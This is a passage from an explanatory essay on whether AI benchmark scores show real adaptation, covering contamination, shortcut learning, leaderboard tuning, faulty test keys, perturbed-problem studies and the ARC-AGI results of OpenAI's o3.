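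Chollet accepts most of this. No learner can get anything from data without making assumptions about it, and he thinks people learn some things so quickly because they are born with some of these assumptions. He takes his list of them from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that infants have some grasp of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. People are less flexible where these assumptions don't help. They are good at finding a short route through a modest number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb.

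He replies that only relevant preparation counts. Evolution can pass on only what stayed stable over long periods and affected survival, so people can't have inherited knowledge of how to drive or play chess. In the formula, priors are the share of a task's solution that the learner starts with, and for most modern tasks the inborn share should be small. The definition also doesn't require complete novelty. Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1, and even extreme generalization involves tasks that share something abstract with earlier ones.

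A stricter standard would be hard to use. *RAPid-Learn* (2022), which presents a method for agents that meet unexpected obstacles, defines a novelty as something an agent can't derive from either its cognitive abilities or its past experience. Taken literally, this means that an unfamiliar puzzle isn't novel to a system that can solve it by reasoning.

The objection does undermine precise comparisons between people and machines. Chollet admits that psychologists haven't settled what knowledge is inborn, and nobody can say how much of an adult's life is relevant to a given puzzle. It is plausible that people can learn a new board game from far less experience than a system like OpenAI Five needed for Dota 2, but we can't put a reliable number on the difference. Comparing a system with itself avoids some of this trouble. Researchers can take a task the system already does well, change something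 its strategy depends on, and measure how far its performance falls and how much experience it needs to recover.

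## Why a rising score may not show adaptation

Comparing a system's scores before and after a change to the test is also a good way to find out what the original score showed. Researchers have rebuilt test sets from scratch, swapped the numbers in school mathematics problems and altered the rules of familiar games, and scores have usually fallen. How much the drop matters depends on what someone wanted to infer from the original score.

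### From a score to an ability

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the inference as

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for some assumptions, and I for the conclusion. The literature on psychological testing compares the steps between a score and a conclusion to the spans of a bridge, where one failed span can be enough to bring down the inference.

The shortest inference, as with MNIST, is from performance on the test items to performance on more items from the same source. A longer inference, to other benchmarks for the same task, requires that performance hold up when the problems and data change somewhat, and that the result not depend on one choice of metric. The inference to the task itself, such as recognising objects in general, is longer still. It requires a benchmark that captures what matters about the task, data that cover the task, and a metric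 that reflects what we mean by success. For claims about a general capability of a language model, Freiesleben and Zezulka also ask for a theory of what that capability is and for test items that the theory connects to it.

Psychologists have names for two ways a test can fail to measure what it is meant to measure. A driving test on empty roads has "construct underrepresentation", because it leaves out part of what driving involves. A mathematics test in difficult English has "construct irrelevance", because reading ability affects the score. If we use Chollet's definition as our theory of adaptation, ordinary benchmarks underrepresent it, because they measure skill but not the priors and experience behind it. Even a perfectly made benchmark of this kind would have this problem, and most have other problems too.

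### Test items in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj describe how the precautions against it have changed. The ImageNet organisers could withhold the test labels. Developers now train models on much of the web, where many test questions appear. Auditors therefore look for contamination after training, for example by searching for runs of words that the test and the training data share, but outsiders rarely have access to the training data.

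In *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Deng, Zhao and colleagues tested whether models had already seen benchmark questions. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, hid one of the wrong answers, and asked the model to fill it in. Someone who knows the subject can give the right answer, but has little chance of guessing the exact wording of a wrong one. GPT-4 reproduced the hidden answer exactly 57% of the time. This is strong evidence that it had seen the questions, though it doesn't show how much that raised its score.

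*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measured how much models' scores dropped on new problems similar to those in GSM8K, a public set of school word problems. The researchers hired people to write roughly 1,200 problems of the same style and difficulty, and kept them private. Some families of models scored up to about 8 points lower on the new problems, and the models with larger drops also tended to be better at reproducing GSM8K items word for word. The leading models of the time scored only slightly lower.

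Contamination is real, but it can't explain most of the rise in scores. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The problems were new, so the systems could not have memorised the answers, although they had certainly trained on many older olympiad problems.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that leads to right answers on the benchmark but wrong ones elsewhere. It still works on items that are new to the model, as long as they come from the same source.

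*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) tested people and neural networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named one of the two objects, they went by shape 96% of the time. A standard ImageNet network did so only 22% of the time and otherwise went by texture, answering "elephant" for the cat. Ordinary photographs would not reveal this reliance on texture, because things with elephant skin are nearly always elephants.

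In an early dataset of questions about images, "tennis" was the right answer to about 40% of questions that began "What sport is", so a model could do fairly well without using the picture. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2018) divided the same questions again so that the common answers differed between training and test. The accuracy of one well-known model fell from about 52% to about 25%.

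Larger models can stop relying on a shortcut. In 2023, researchers at Google reported that a vision model with 22 billion parameters, trained on billions of images, relied on shape rather than texture 87% of the time. Texture bias was a property of certain networks and their training data, so it was a mistake to treat it as a permanent limit on neural networks.

### Tuning to the test

Developers can also fit a system to a benchmark without training on any of its items. They try many versions, keep the one that scores best, and publish its score.

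Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Longpre, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that undisclosed private testing benefited a few companies, which could try several versions of a model before making one public. Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

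Picking the best of 27 can raise the reported rating even if all 27 are equally good. If chance moves each measured rating up or down with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest of the 27 will be on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so the company can report a gain of about 10 points without having improved anything. By comparison, the top models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's annual AI Index (2026). A 22-point lead means winning about 53% of votes.

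If a model's gain came from luck alone, new votes after its release would gradually erase it. But versions of a model also differ in tone, length and layout, and a company that selects the version with the style voters like will keep the gain from that style, even if the model is no better at answering questions.

### Faulty tasks

Some items have wrong or incomplete answer keys. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that roughly 20% of ImageNet photographs have more than one plausible label. The top-5 rule, which counts a system as correct if any of its five guesses matches the key, makes up for this only crudely. In their example, a picture shows a miniature schnauzer in a street. A system that guesses the right breed along with "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" gets full marks, while one that guesses two other breeds of schnauzer and a street sign is marked wrong. When experts later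 gave each image all the labels that applied, the differences between models shrank.

Programming benchmarks have a related problem, because the code that checks the answers can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. A model edits the code, and hidden tests check whether the problem is fixed. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

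When a benchmark has both faults, a model that solves a problem correctly in its own way may fail a faulty test, while a model that remembers the original fix will pass it. Near the top of such a benchmark, a gain of a few points may therefore come from better memory of the answers, and both the scores and the ranking of the best models become unreliable.

Faults in a test can lower scores too. In September 2026, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the rulebook of the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, recorded a correction to SciCode, a scientific programming test. The grading software had stopped any program still running after 60 seconds and marked it as failed, even if it was correct. The company raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the models.

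### New photographs of the same things

ImageNet is the best-studied case of what happens to scores on new data. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took images from the same website, Flickr, had paid online workers check the labels in the same way, and then ran existing models on the new images.

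Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new images. AlexNet's first choice was right for 56.5% of the old images and 44.0% of the new ones. But the models' ranking barely changed, and each point of improvement on the old test set came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the newest models lost slightly less than the older ones. If years of tuning to the old test set had caused the fall, the newest models should have lost the most, since their makers had the longest time to tune. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder.

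"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" showed how much accuracy depended on which photographs were chosen for a new test set. Workers had judged whether each candidate photograph showed the object in question. When the new set matched the original images in the share of workers who agreed, average accuracy was 11.8 percentage points lower than on the old test set. When it included only the photographs with the most agreement, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher. Both new sets covered the same 1,000 categories and used photographs from the same website.

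A year later, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues explained most of the remaining fall in accuracy in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). Only a few workers had looked at each photograph, so their level of agreement was a noisy estimate, and choosing photographs by it let in some that were harder than they seemed. After correcting for this, they put the unexplained fall at about 3.6 points instead of 11.7. The replication is therefore better evidence that ImageNet scores were fairly reliable for more photographs of the same kind, though people often cite it as proof that the scores were meaningless.

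Larger changes lowered scores further. For ObjectNet, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked people to photograph household objects in their own homes, following instructions about the room, the camera angle and the way the object was turned. A picture might show a chair lying on its side on a bed, which photographs on the web rarely do. The resulting 50,000 pictures cover 313 types of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113, the models scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. A person who knows chairs can easily recognise one on a bed, so the ImageNet score had measured something narrower than the ability to recognise chairs.

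### What broader training did

In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with short descriptions, such as "a photo of a chair", and chooses the closest match. It needs no training on ImageNet. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues compared CLIP with ResNet-101, an ordinary network trained on ImageNet.

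| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet, rebuilt by Recht and colleagues | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches of ImageNet objects | 25.2% | 60.2% |

The two models tie on ImageNet but are 40 points apart on ObjectNet. This supports the view that more training data can fix poor generalization, but it also shows that models with the same benchmark score can generalize very differently. When OpenAI's researchers fitted CLIP to ImageNet's training images, its ImageNet score rose by more than nine points, to 85.4%, while its average accuracy on the changed test sets fell slightly.

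In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained models on different collections of images to separate the possible causes of the gain in robustness. They attribute it mainly to the variety of the data. The number of images and the use of captions contributed little by themselves.

That finding could mean that varied data taught CLIP to recognise objects under conditions absent from its training, or that its training had included those conditions. Sketches, for example, are common on the internet. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) removed drawings, paintings and other artistic renderings from a large collection of web images, and trained CLIP models on the remaining natural photographs. These models did much worse on artistic renderings, so a good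 part of CLIP's success on such images came from training on similar ones. This is not a problem for someone who wants a classifier that works. But in Chollet's terms, CLIP gained skill largely through more experience, so its scores are only modest evidence that it could handle a kind of image absent from its training.

### Familiar problems with something changed

For language models, changing existing problems is easier than collecting new ones. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates for *GSM-Symbolic* by replacing names and numbers with blanks. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the test, then ran about 25 models on them. Most models did worse on average than on the original problems, and their scores varied between versions. One small model's best and worst scores were about 15 points apart.

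Apple's researchers took this as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning, but the variation is weak evidence for that. If a model gets 80% of such problems right on average, chance alone gives its score on a set of 100 a standard deviation of up to √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores then typically lie up to 18 points apart. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made a similar criticism in 2025 and noted that the new problems often contained larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder. GPT-4o, the strongest ordinary model in Apple's study, lost almost no accuracy.

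The researchers also added a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer, and this second change was more revealing. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but several models subtracted five. Accuracy fell by about 65 points for the worst-affected model and by 17.5 for o1-preview. School problems seldom contain irrelevant numbers, so using every number is a good shortcut, but it fails on problems like this one. o1-preview relied on that shortcut much less than the small models did, but it still relied on it to some extent.

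*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 tasks, each in its usual form and in a counterfactual form with changed rules. In the arithmetic task, the models had to add in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 14 + 27 equals 42 rather than 41. In the chess task, knights and bishops swapped starting places, and the models had to decide whether a series of opening moves was legal. The researchers also asked simpler questions to check whether the models understood the new rules.

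GPT-4 did clearly worse on the counterfactual version of every task, even where it had understood the change, but it usually did better than chance. Its skill was partly general and partly tied to the usual conditions, and "reasoning or reciting" is a false choice if a model does both. People would also make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10, although most could get the answers right if they took their time.

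Reasoning models take time before they answer. In 2024, McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested o1-preview on decoding messages in which every letter had been moved along the alphabet by a fixed number of places. It was far better than earlier models, but it decoded 92% of messages when the answer was a very likely piece of English and only 47% when it was a very unlikely one, although the procedure is the same for both. Training in long reasoning had reduced the model's dependence on familiar material but had not removed it.

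### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 another Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, started a much bigger argument. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models four puzzles that could be made larger step by step without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution has 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

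Reasoning models did no better than ordinary models on small puzzles, but considerably better on medium-sized ones. Both kinds failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less before answering, although they had room for more. Giving the models the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt made little difference. The researchers concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving ability.

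Alex Lawsen answered within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). He pointed out that the models had received zero on some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross under the puzzle's restrictions in a boat that holds three. He also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions would not fit within the output limit. When he asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, models wrote correct programs for 15 disks.

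The objection about the river crossing puzzle is decisive, but the objection about output length holds only for the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. At about ten tokens a move, solving a 15-disk puzzle takes about 330,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. But accuracy had already fallen to around zero at ten disks, where the solution takes 1,023 moves and about 10,000 tokens.

Even there, the failure doesn't necessarily show that the models didn't understand the puzzle. A solution counted only if every move was right. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 1,023 moves without a mistake in about 36% of attempts; at 99%, it will almost never do so. People would also do badly if they had to write out a thousand moves without making notes or checking their work. The test partly measured accuracy over a long series of routine steps, which is different from finding the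 method.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated the experiments. The failure on river crossings disappeared when they used only puzzles that had solutions, and models solved some with more than 100 pairs. The models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when they could work through it in stages. But the Tower of Hanoi is an odd choice for testing adaptation, because it is one of the most familiar puzzles in computer science and adding disks makes the solution longer without making the puzzle new.

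### Keeping the questions private

Keeping test questions secret is the obvious remedy for contamination and tuning. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks into one score. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to private test sets "to prevent gaming" and dropped GPQA Diamond because models had saturated it. It went further with version 5 on 28 October. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, 60% of the index now uses private questions or hidden answers.

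Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* labels four of the index's nine benchmarks "private dataset", and these four make up 50% of the index's weight. A physics benchmark whose makers grade the answers on their own server accounts for another 10%.

In the new version, the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 46. Moonshot had announced Kimi's weights but not yet released them, and the best model with published weights scored 32. IT之家 suggests that open models had earned some of their earlier points by practicing on public questions, and lost those points when the questions were secret.

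Secrecy may explain part of the wider gap, but the individual results don't fit that explanation well. Kimi trailed most noticeably on two benchmarks, neither of which Artificial Analysis labels as private. It scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, a set of expert-level academic questions, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, and 34% on a set of scientific computing tasks, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. On FrontierCode 2.0, which is private, a DeepSeek model with published weights scored 28% and beat Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%. Artificial Analysis changed the index's content and its secrecy at the same time, and the change in content seems to explain much of the wider gap.

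FrontierCode is also a useful change because it brings the metric closer to what people mean by good programming, which secrecy alone would not do. Its 132 tasks come from real software projects, and edits are graded on whether a maintainer would accept them, not only on whether the code runs. An edit with one serious fault scores zero.

A model's score on the index also depends on how much test-time compute it uses. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 23 points higher at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, while the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. That 23-point difference is nearly twice the gap between the best closed model and Kimi.

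Private questions have limits too. Artificial Analysis runs models through their providers' interfaces, so the providers receive the questions, though not the answers. The same risk applies to ARC-AGI's semi-private set. Even when questions stay secret, developers can practise on similar tasks, as the winners of the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition did.

### Inflated scores, or scores for something else

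Taken alone, the ImageNet experiments suggest that benchmark scores are too high but rank systems in the right order. Freiesleben and Zezulka roughly hold this view for image classification. They cite one study in which 16 ImageNet models kept almost the same order on other image datasets, and another in which six well-known methods brought similar gains when researchers trained them from scratch on a different collection of images. The order is enough if we only want to know whether methods have improved.

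The order is reliable in these cases partly because nearly all the models had trained on the same photographs, so a better score had to come from a better method. When the training data differ, the order can fail, as it did for CLIP and ResNet-101. Language models also differ in their training data, so a higher score may reflect a better learner or just more relevant training.

Models that score high on ordinary problems have mostly also lost the least when researchers changed the problems. GPT-4o and o1-preview held up better than small models in Apple's tests, and the newest networks held up slightly better than AlexNet on the rebuilt ImageNet. Whatever raised the ordinary scores also raised scores on the changed problems, so it goes too far to say that ordinary scores measure only something other than adaptation, such as recall of familiar patterns.

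Rising scores don't show that the models became better at adapting, because broader knowledge would also raise scores. These experiments can't distinguish the two explanations, since none measured how much relevant experience a model already had or how much it needed to recover. A model that adds correctly in base 9 may have worked out how to do it, or may have practised number bases in training.

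Apple published its templates, so developers can now train on altered school problems. Success on the same test is therefore much weaker evidence of adaptation than it would have been when the test first appeared. A failure is still informative, provided that the test is fair and the model had room to answer.

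## ARC-AGI-1 and the o3 result

Chollet gave each ARC puzzle its own rule so that practice would help much less than it does with altered school problems. The original set, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus of 2019, is now called ARC-AGI-1. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Chollet defines as a system that efficiently learns new skills and solves problems nobody designed or trained it for. Language models scored close to zero for years, and Chollet took this as evidence that they could not adapt to novelty. In December 2024, a preview of o3 scored 87.5%.

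### The puzzles

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each task has at least two demonstration pairs, typically three, each made up of an input grid and the output grid that the task's rule produces from it. Grids are at most 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input to produce the whole output grid, including its height and width. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong, but the solver gets two attempts.

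One puzzle contains coloured rectangles and a few single blue squares. In the outputs, lines join the blue squares and some of the rectangles have turned blue. A solver might first guess that the largest rectangles change colour, then reject this idea after seeing an example where a small one changes. The rule is to draw lines between the blue squares and turn every rectangle they cross blue. The test input has its squares and rectangles in new places, so copying an earlier output won't work. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, chose this puzzle because he could solve it and o3 could not.

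The puzzle requires some idea of an object, a line and an intersection, but no language or facts about the world. Chollet intended all the tasks to assume only this kind of core knowledge, which he thinks people have from early childhood.

Language models usually get the puzzles in a less convenient form than people do. *Beating ARC the hard way* (2024) points out that people see a picture, while the model receives lists of numbers, each standing for a colour. A vertical line in the picture becomes the same number repeated once in each row, scattered through a long string of text.

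There are four sets of tasks, which Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes in her essay *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*

| Set | Tasks | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | Anyone |
| Public evaluation (harder) | 400 | Anyone |
| Semi-private | 100 | The organisers, and companies whose models take the test |
| Private | 100 | The organisers only |

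The semi-private set exists because testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to its company's servers. ARC Prize, a non-profit that grew out of a competition Chollet and Mike Knoop launched in June 2024, uses this set for commercial models and keeps the private set for the competition. The competition offered $600,000 for a score of 85%, but entries had to run on its servers without internet access, so o3 could not take part.

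### How well people do

In *H-ARC* (2024), LeGris, Vong and colleagues gave the 800 public tasks to 1,729 online workers. Each worker did one practice puzzle and then, in most cases, five random tasks, with three attempts at each. On average they solved 76.2% of the training tasks and 64.2% of the public evaluation tasks. With only two attempts, as ARC Prize allows, the averages were 72.6% and 60.2%. About ten people tried each task, and 790 of the 800 tasks were solved by at least one person.

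The workers varied a lot. About a third of them solved every evaluation task they tried, and a sixth solved none. Some dropped out before finishing, so LeGris and colleagues could only estimate that the average score with three attempts on the evaluation tasks was between 55.9% and 68.9%. The two people who tested the private set scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task. "Human level" on ARC-AGI-1 can therefore mean from about 60% to 98%, depending on the tasks and on whether it refers to a typical online worker or a very good solver.

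### From GPT-3 to o1

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. The scores for o1 come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which covers the early version, and its *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025). All the scores below are for the semi-private set, except perhaps GPT-3's, for which Chollet doesn't name a set.

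| System | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 14% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 18% |
| o1 (December 2024), low / medium / high effort | 20.5% / 31% / 35% |
| o3 preview (December 2024), 6 samples per task | 75.7% |
| o3 preview (December 2024), 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% |

The top rows of the table are some of the best evidence for the claim that scaling doesn't produce adaptation. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, language models improved greatly on ordinary benchmarks but gained only five points on ARC-AGI-1, which most people find manageable.

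Other results from the same period make this evidence less clear. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at Redwood Research, scored 43% using GPT-4o, which scored 5% by itself. He had the model write about 2,000 short programs for each task, then chose among them by running them on the demonstration pairs. Similar methods had raised the best score on the semi-private set to 53.6% by early December 2024, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub*. GPT-4o's training hadn't changed, so it must already have had much of the knowledge these tasks needed, even though it rarely combined that knowledge in a single answer.

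The benchmark also has a problem. According to ARC Prize, a computer could solve at least half of ARC-AGI-1 without AI, by trying enormous numbers of simple programs. A score below 50% therefore doesn't necessarily reflect adaptation.

o1-preview did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the public evaluation tasks and took more than ten times as long. ARC Prize described o1 as a move from memorising answers to memorising reasoning, and expected systems like it to go on struggling with problems that needed entirely new reasoning. Three months later, o3 did far better than that would suggest.

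### The December 2024 preview

OpenAI let ARC Prize test the preview before the announcement on 20 December. o3 produced six answers to each task in the first run and 1,024 in the second. As Mitchell understands it, the system then submitted the answer that came up most often. The first run scored 75.7% and fell within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit for its public leaderboard. The second used about 172 times as much computation and scored 87.5%.

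In the second run, o3 used the extra computation to make more attempts at each task, not longer ones. The first run used 33.5 million tokens for 100 tasks and the second used 5.7 billion, which comes to about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both cases. Taking a vote over more attempts cut o3's errors roughly in half.

On the 400 public evaluation tasks, the preview scored 82.8% in the cheaper setting and 91.5% in the more expensive one. People tested by LeGris and colleagues on the same tasks averaged 60.2% with two attempts. The preview scored well above a typical online worker, though these tasks had been on the internet for five years. On the semi-private tasks, it scored lower than the two testers had on the private set.

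OpenAI never published the cost of these runs, so ARC Prize estimated it by multiplying the number of tokens by the price of whichever OpenAI model seemed closest. The estimate has been revised twice.

| Estimate | 6 attempts per task | 1,024 attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| First published | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025 | $200 | up to $30,000 |
| December 2025 | $26 | $4,560 |

People had told the philosopher Toby Ord that o3's cost wouldn't matter because prices would soon fall. Ord (2025) pointed to the March revision and replied that the price had gone up tenfold, though only the estimate had risen. The successive estimates for six attempts work out to about $60, $600 and $80 per million tokens for the same 335,000 tokens. On the March estimate, the cheaper run would have cost about $20,000 in total and exceeded the limit it had officially met.

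### What Chollet concluded

Chollet, who had been one of the best-known sceptics about language models, called the o3 preview a genuine breakthrough and "a system capable of adapting to tasks it has never encountered before".

In Chollet's view, a language model is a store of millions of small programs learned from human writing, and a prompt retrieves one for the model to run. This can produce any amount of skill at familiar tasks, but a new task requires combining several programs into one that isn't in the store. Chollet thought o3 did this by searching through many possible chains of reasoning, probably with a second model to judge which were promising. He admitted this was speculation, and Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought o3 might be a single language model writing out its reasoning without searching.

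Chollet also wrote that giving GPT-4 more computation could not have produced these results, and that progress would depend on new ideas. The first claim is plausible given the scores from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, but the o3 result doesn't count against scaling in general. Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning was a new method, but OpenAI then scaled it, and the last 12 points came only from more test-time compute.

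Chollet didn't think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. Early results from ARC-AGI-2, the next version of the test, also suggested that o3 might score under 30% even with a great deal of computation, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. (The version of o3 that OpenAI released scored under 3%.) He argued that AGI hasn't arrived as long as people can still invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

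### Practice on ARC tasks

OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training set, or 300 tasks, and ARC Prize had no version without this training to compare it with. Mitchell wanted to know whether o3 could have done as well without the training. She liked ARC partly because a solver was supposed to need little or no practice on such puzzles, and she was a little disappointed that the winners of the 2024 competition had relied on a lot of practice. By comparison, the workers in LeGris and colleagues' study had one practice puzzle.

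The preview's score is still some evidence of adaptation, though practice on the training set makes it weaker. The training set exists so that systems can learn the format and the core knowledge. The test tasks have different rules, so remembering the solutions to 300 training tasks wouldn't solve them. The winners of the 2024 competition had also trained on the public tasks and many variations of them, and they scored about 55% on the private set.

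The o3 model that OpenAI released four months later, in April 2025, gave some evidence of how much the practice had mattered. OpenAI said that it had not trained this model directly on ARC-AGI, although the training data probably included some of the public tasks. ARC Prize reported in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) that the model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort.

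OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the one that scored 75.7%, used less test-time compute, could take images as input, and had been adjusted for chat and other products. Any of these differences could account for part of the drop to 53%, so the drop may not be entirely the effect of practice on ARC tasks. We can say with some confidence only that practice doesn't explain all of o3's advance over o1, because the released o3 had no direct training on ARC tasks and still beat o1's best score of 35% by 18 points.

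At high effort, the released model returned answers for only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. Its score on all 100 could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%, depending on the 63 missing answers. The 82% is not a reliable estimate of that score because the tasks it answered first tended to be easier.

The December figures therefore come from a model that customers never got to use. The released o3's best complete result on this test is 53%.

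### Cost and brute force

Right after the announcement, Mitchell wrote that solving the puzzles by "brute-force compute" defeated their purpose. She soon withdrew the phrase because o3's language model guided each attempt, but she still thought a good solver should use little computation. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task, less than any estimate of o3's cost.

Literal brute force can't explain the scores. A 10-by-10 grid with ten colours can be filled in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, so 1,024 random guesses would almost certainly miss the right one. The system also had no answer key to check its attempts against. Voting could pick the correct grid only if that grid came up more often than any particular wrong one, so o3 must have been finding the rule in a fair share of its attempts.

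Cost matters less to whether o3 adapted than to whether anyone would want to pay for it, since Chollet's measure of intelligence ignores computation. OpenAI cut the price of the released o3 by 80% in June 2025 (Willison, 2025). *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, an article on GPT-5.2, describes that model's efficiency gains as "stark" compared with the roughly $4,500 per task that a score of 88% had cost a year earlier. The cost objection therefore looks dated as a point about AI in general, but it still fairly describes what the preview needed in 2024.

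### Large grids

Mikel Bober-Irizar, an AI researcher who analysed o3's failures, suggested in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* that o3's improvement might look larger than it was because o3 was the first model that could cope with grids of the size ARC uses. The largest grids have 900 cells, and a model that loses its place in a list of 900 numbers will fail even if it has understood the rule. If this held back several earlier models, a modest improvement in handling long lists could produce a large jump in the score.

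Grid size affects people's performance much less. LeGris and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the size of the output grid and people's success on the training tasks, and none on the evaluation tasks.

If Bober-Irizar is right, earlier language models were better at finding rules than GPT-4o's 5% suggests, and the preview's score exaggerates how much o3 had improved at it. That would weaken both sides' favourite evidence. He also gave the natural objection that we should expect a generally intelligent system to handle a grid of this size.

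### Did o3 find the intended rules?

Mitchell's main question was whether o3 had solved the puzzles by using the concepts they were meant to test. She gave the example of a neural network that had learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball at bricks. When researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the network played far worse. It had apparently learned which action went with which arrangement of pixels, without learning a general concept of a paddle. Mitchell wanted o3 tested on variations of the same tasks and on the same concepts in other settings.

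Mitchell and her colleagues had already made a benchmark for this purpose, ConceptARC, which has puzzles in the ARC format built around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), her group gave 480 test items to the released o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models had to state the rule as well as produce the grid. The researchers judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the demonstrations, or wrong.

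In one puzzle, the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the colours that occur least often, sort them by code number, and return the second, or the only one if there is just one. To use invented examples, both rules return 4 for the row 2 4 7 and 3 for the row 1 1 3 8 8. But for the row 4 2 7, the intended rule returns 2 and Claude's returns 4. Claude's rule happened to give the right answer on the actual test item, so a score based on grids alone would have counted it as a success.

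With text input, medium effort and the ability to run Python code, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27% of its correct grids, while people did so for about 7% of theirs. The models' rules also mentioned cells, rows and numbers more often than people's did, and shapes and objects less often.

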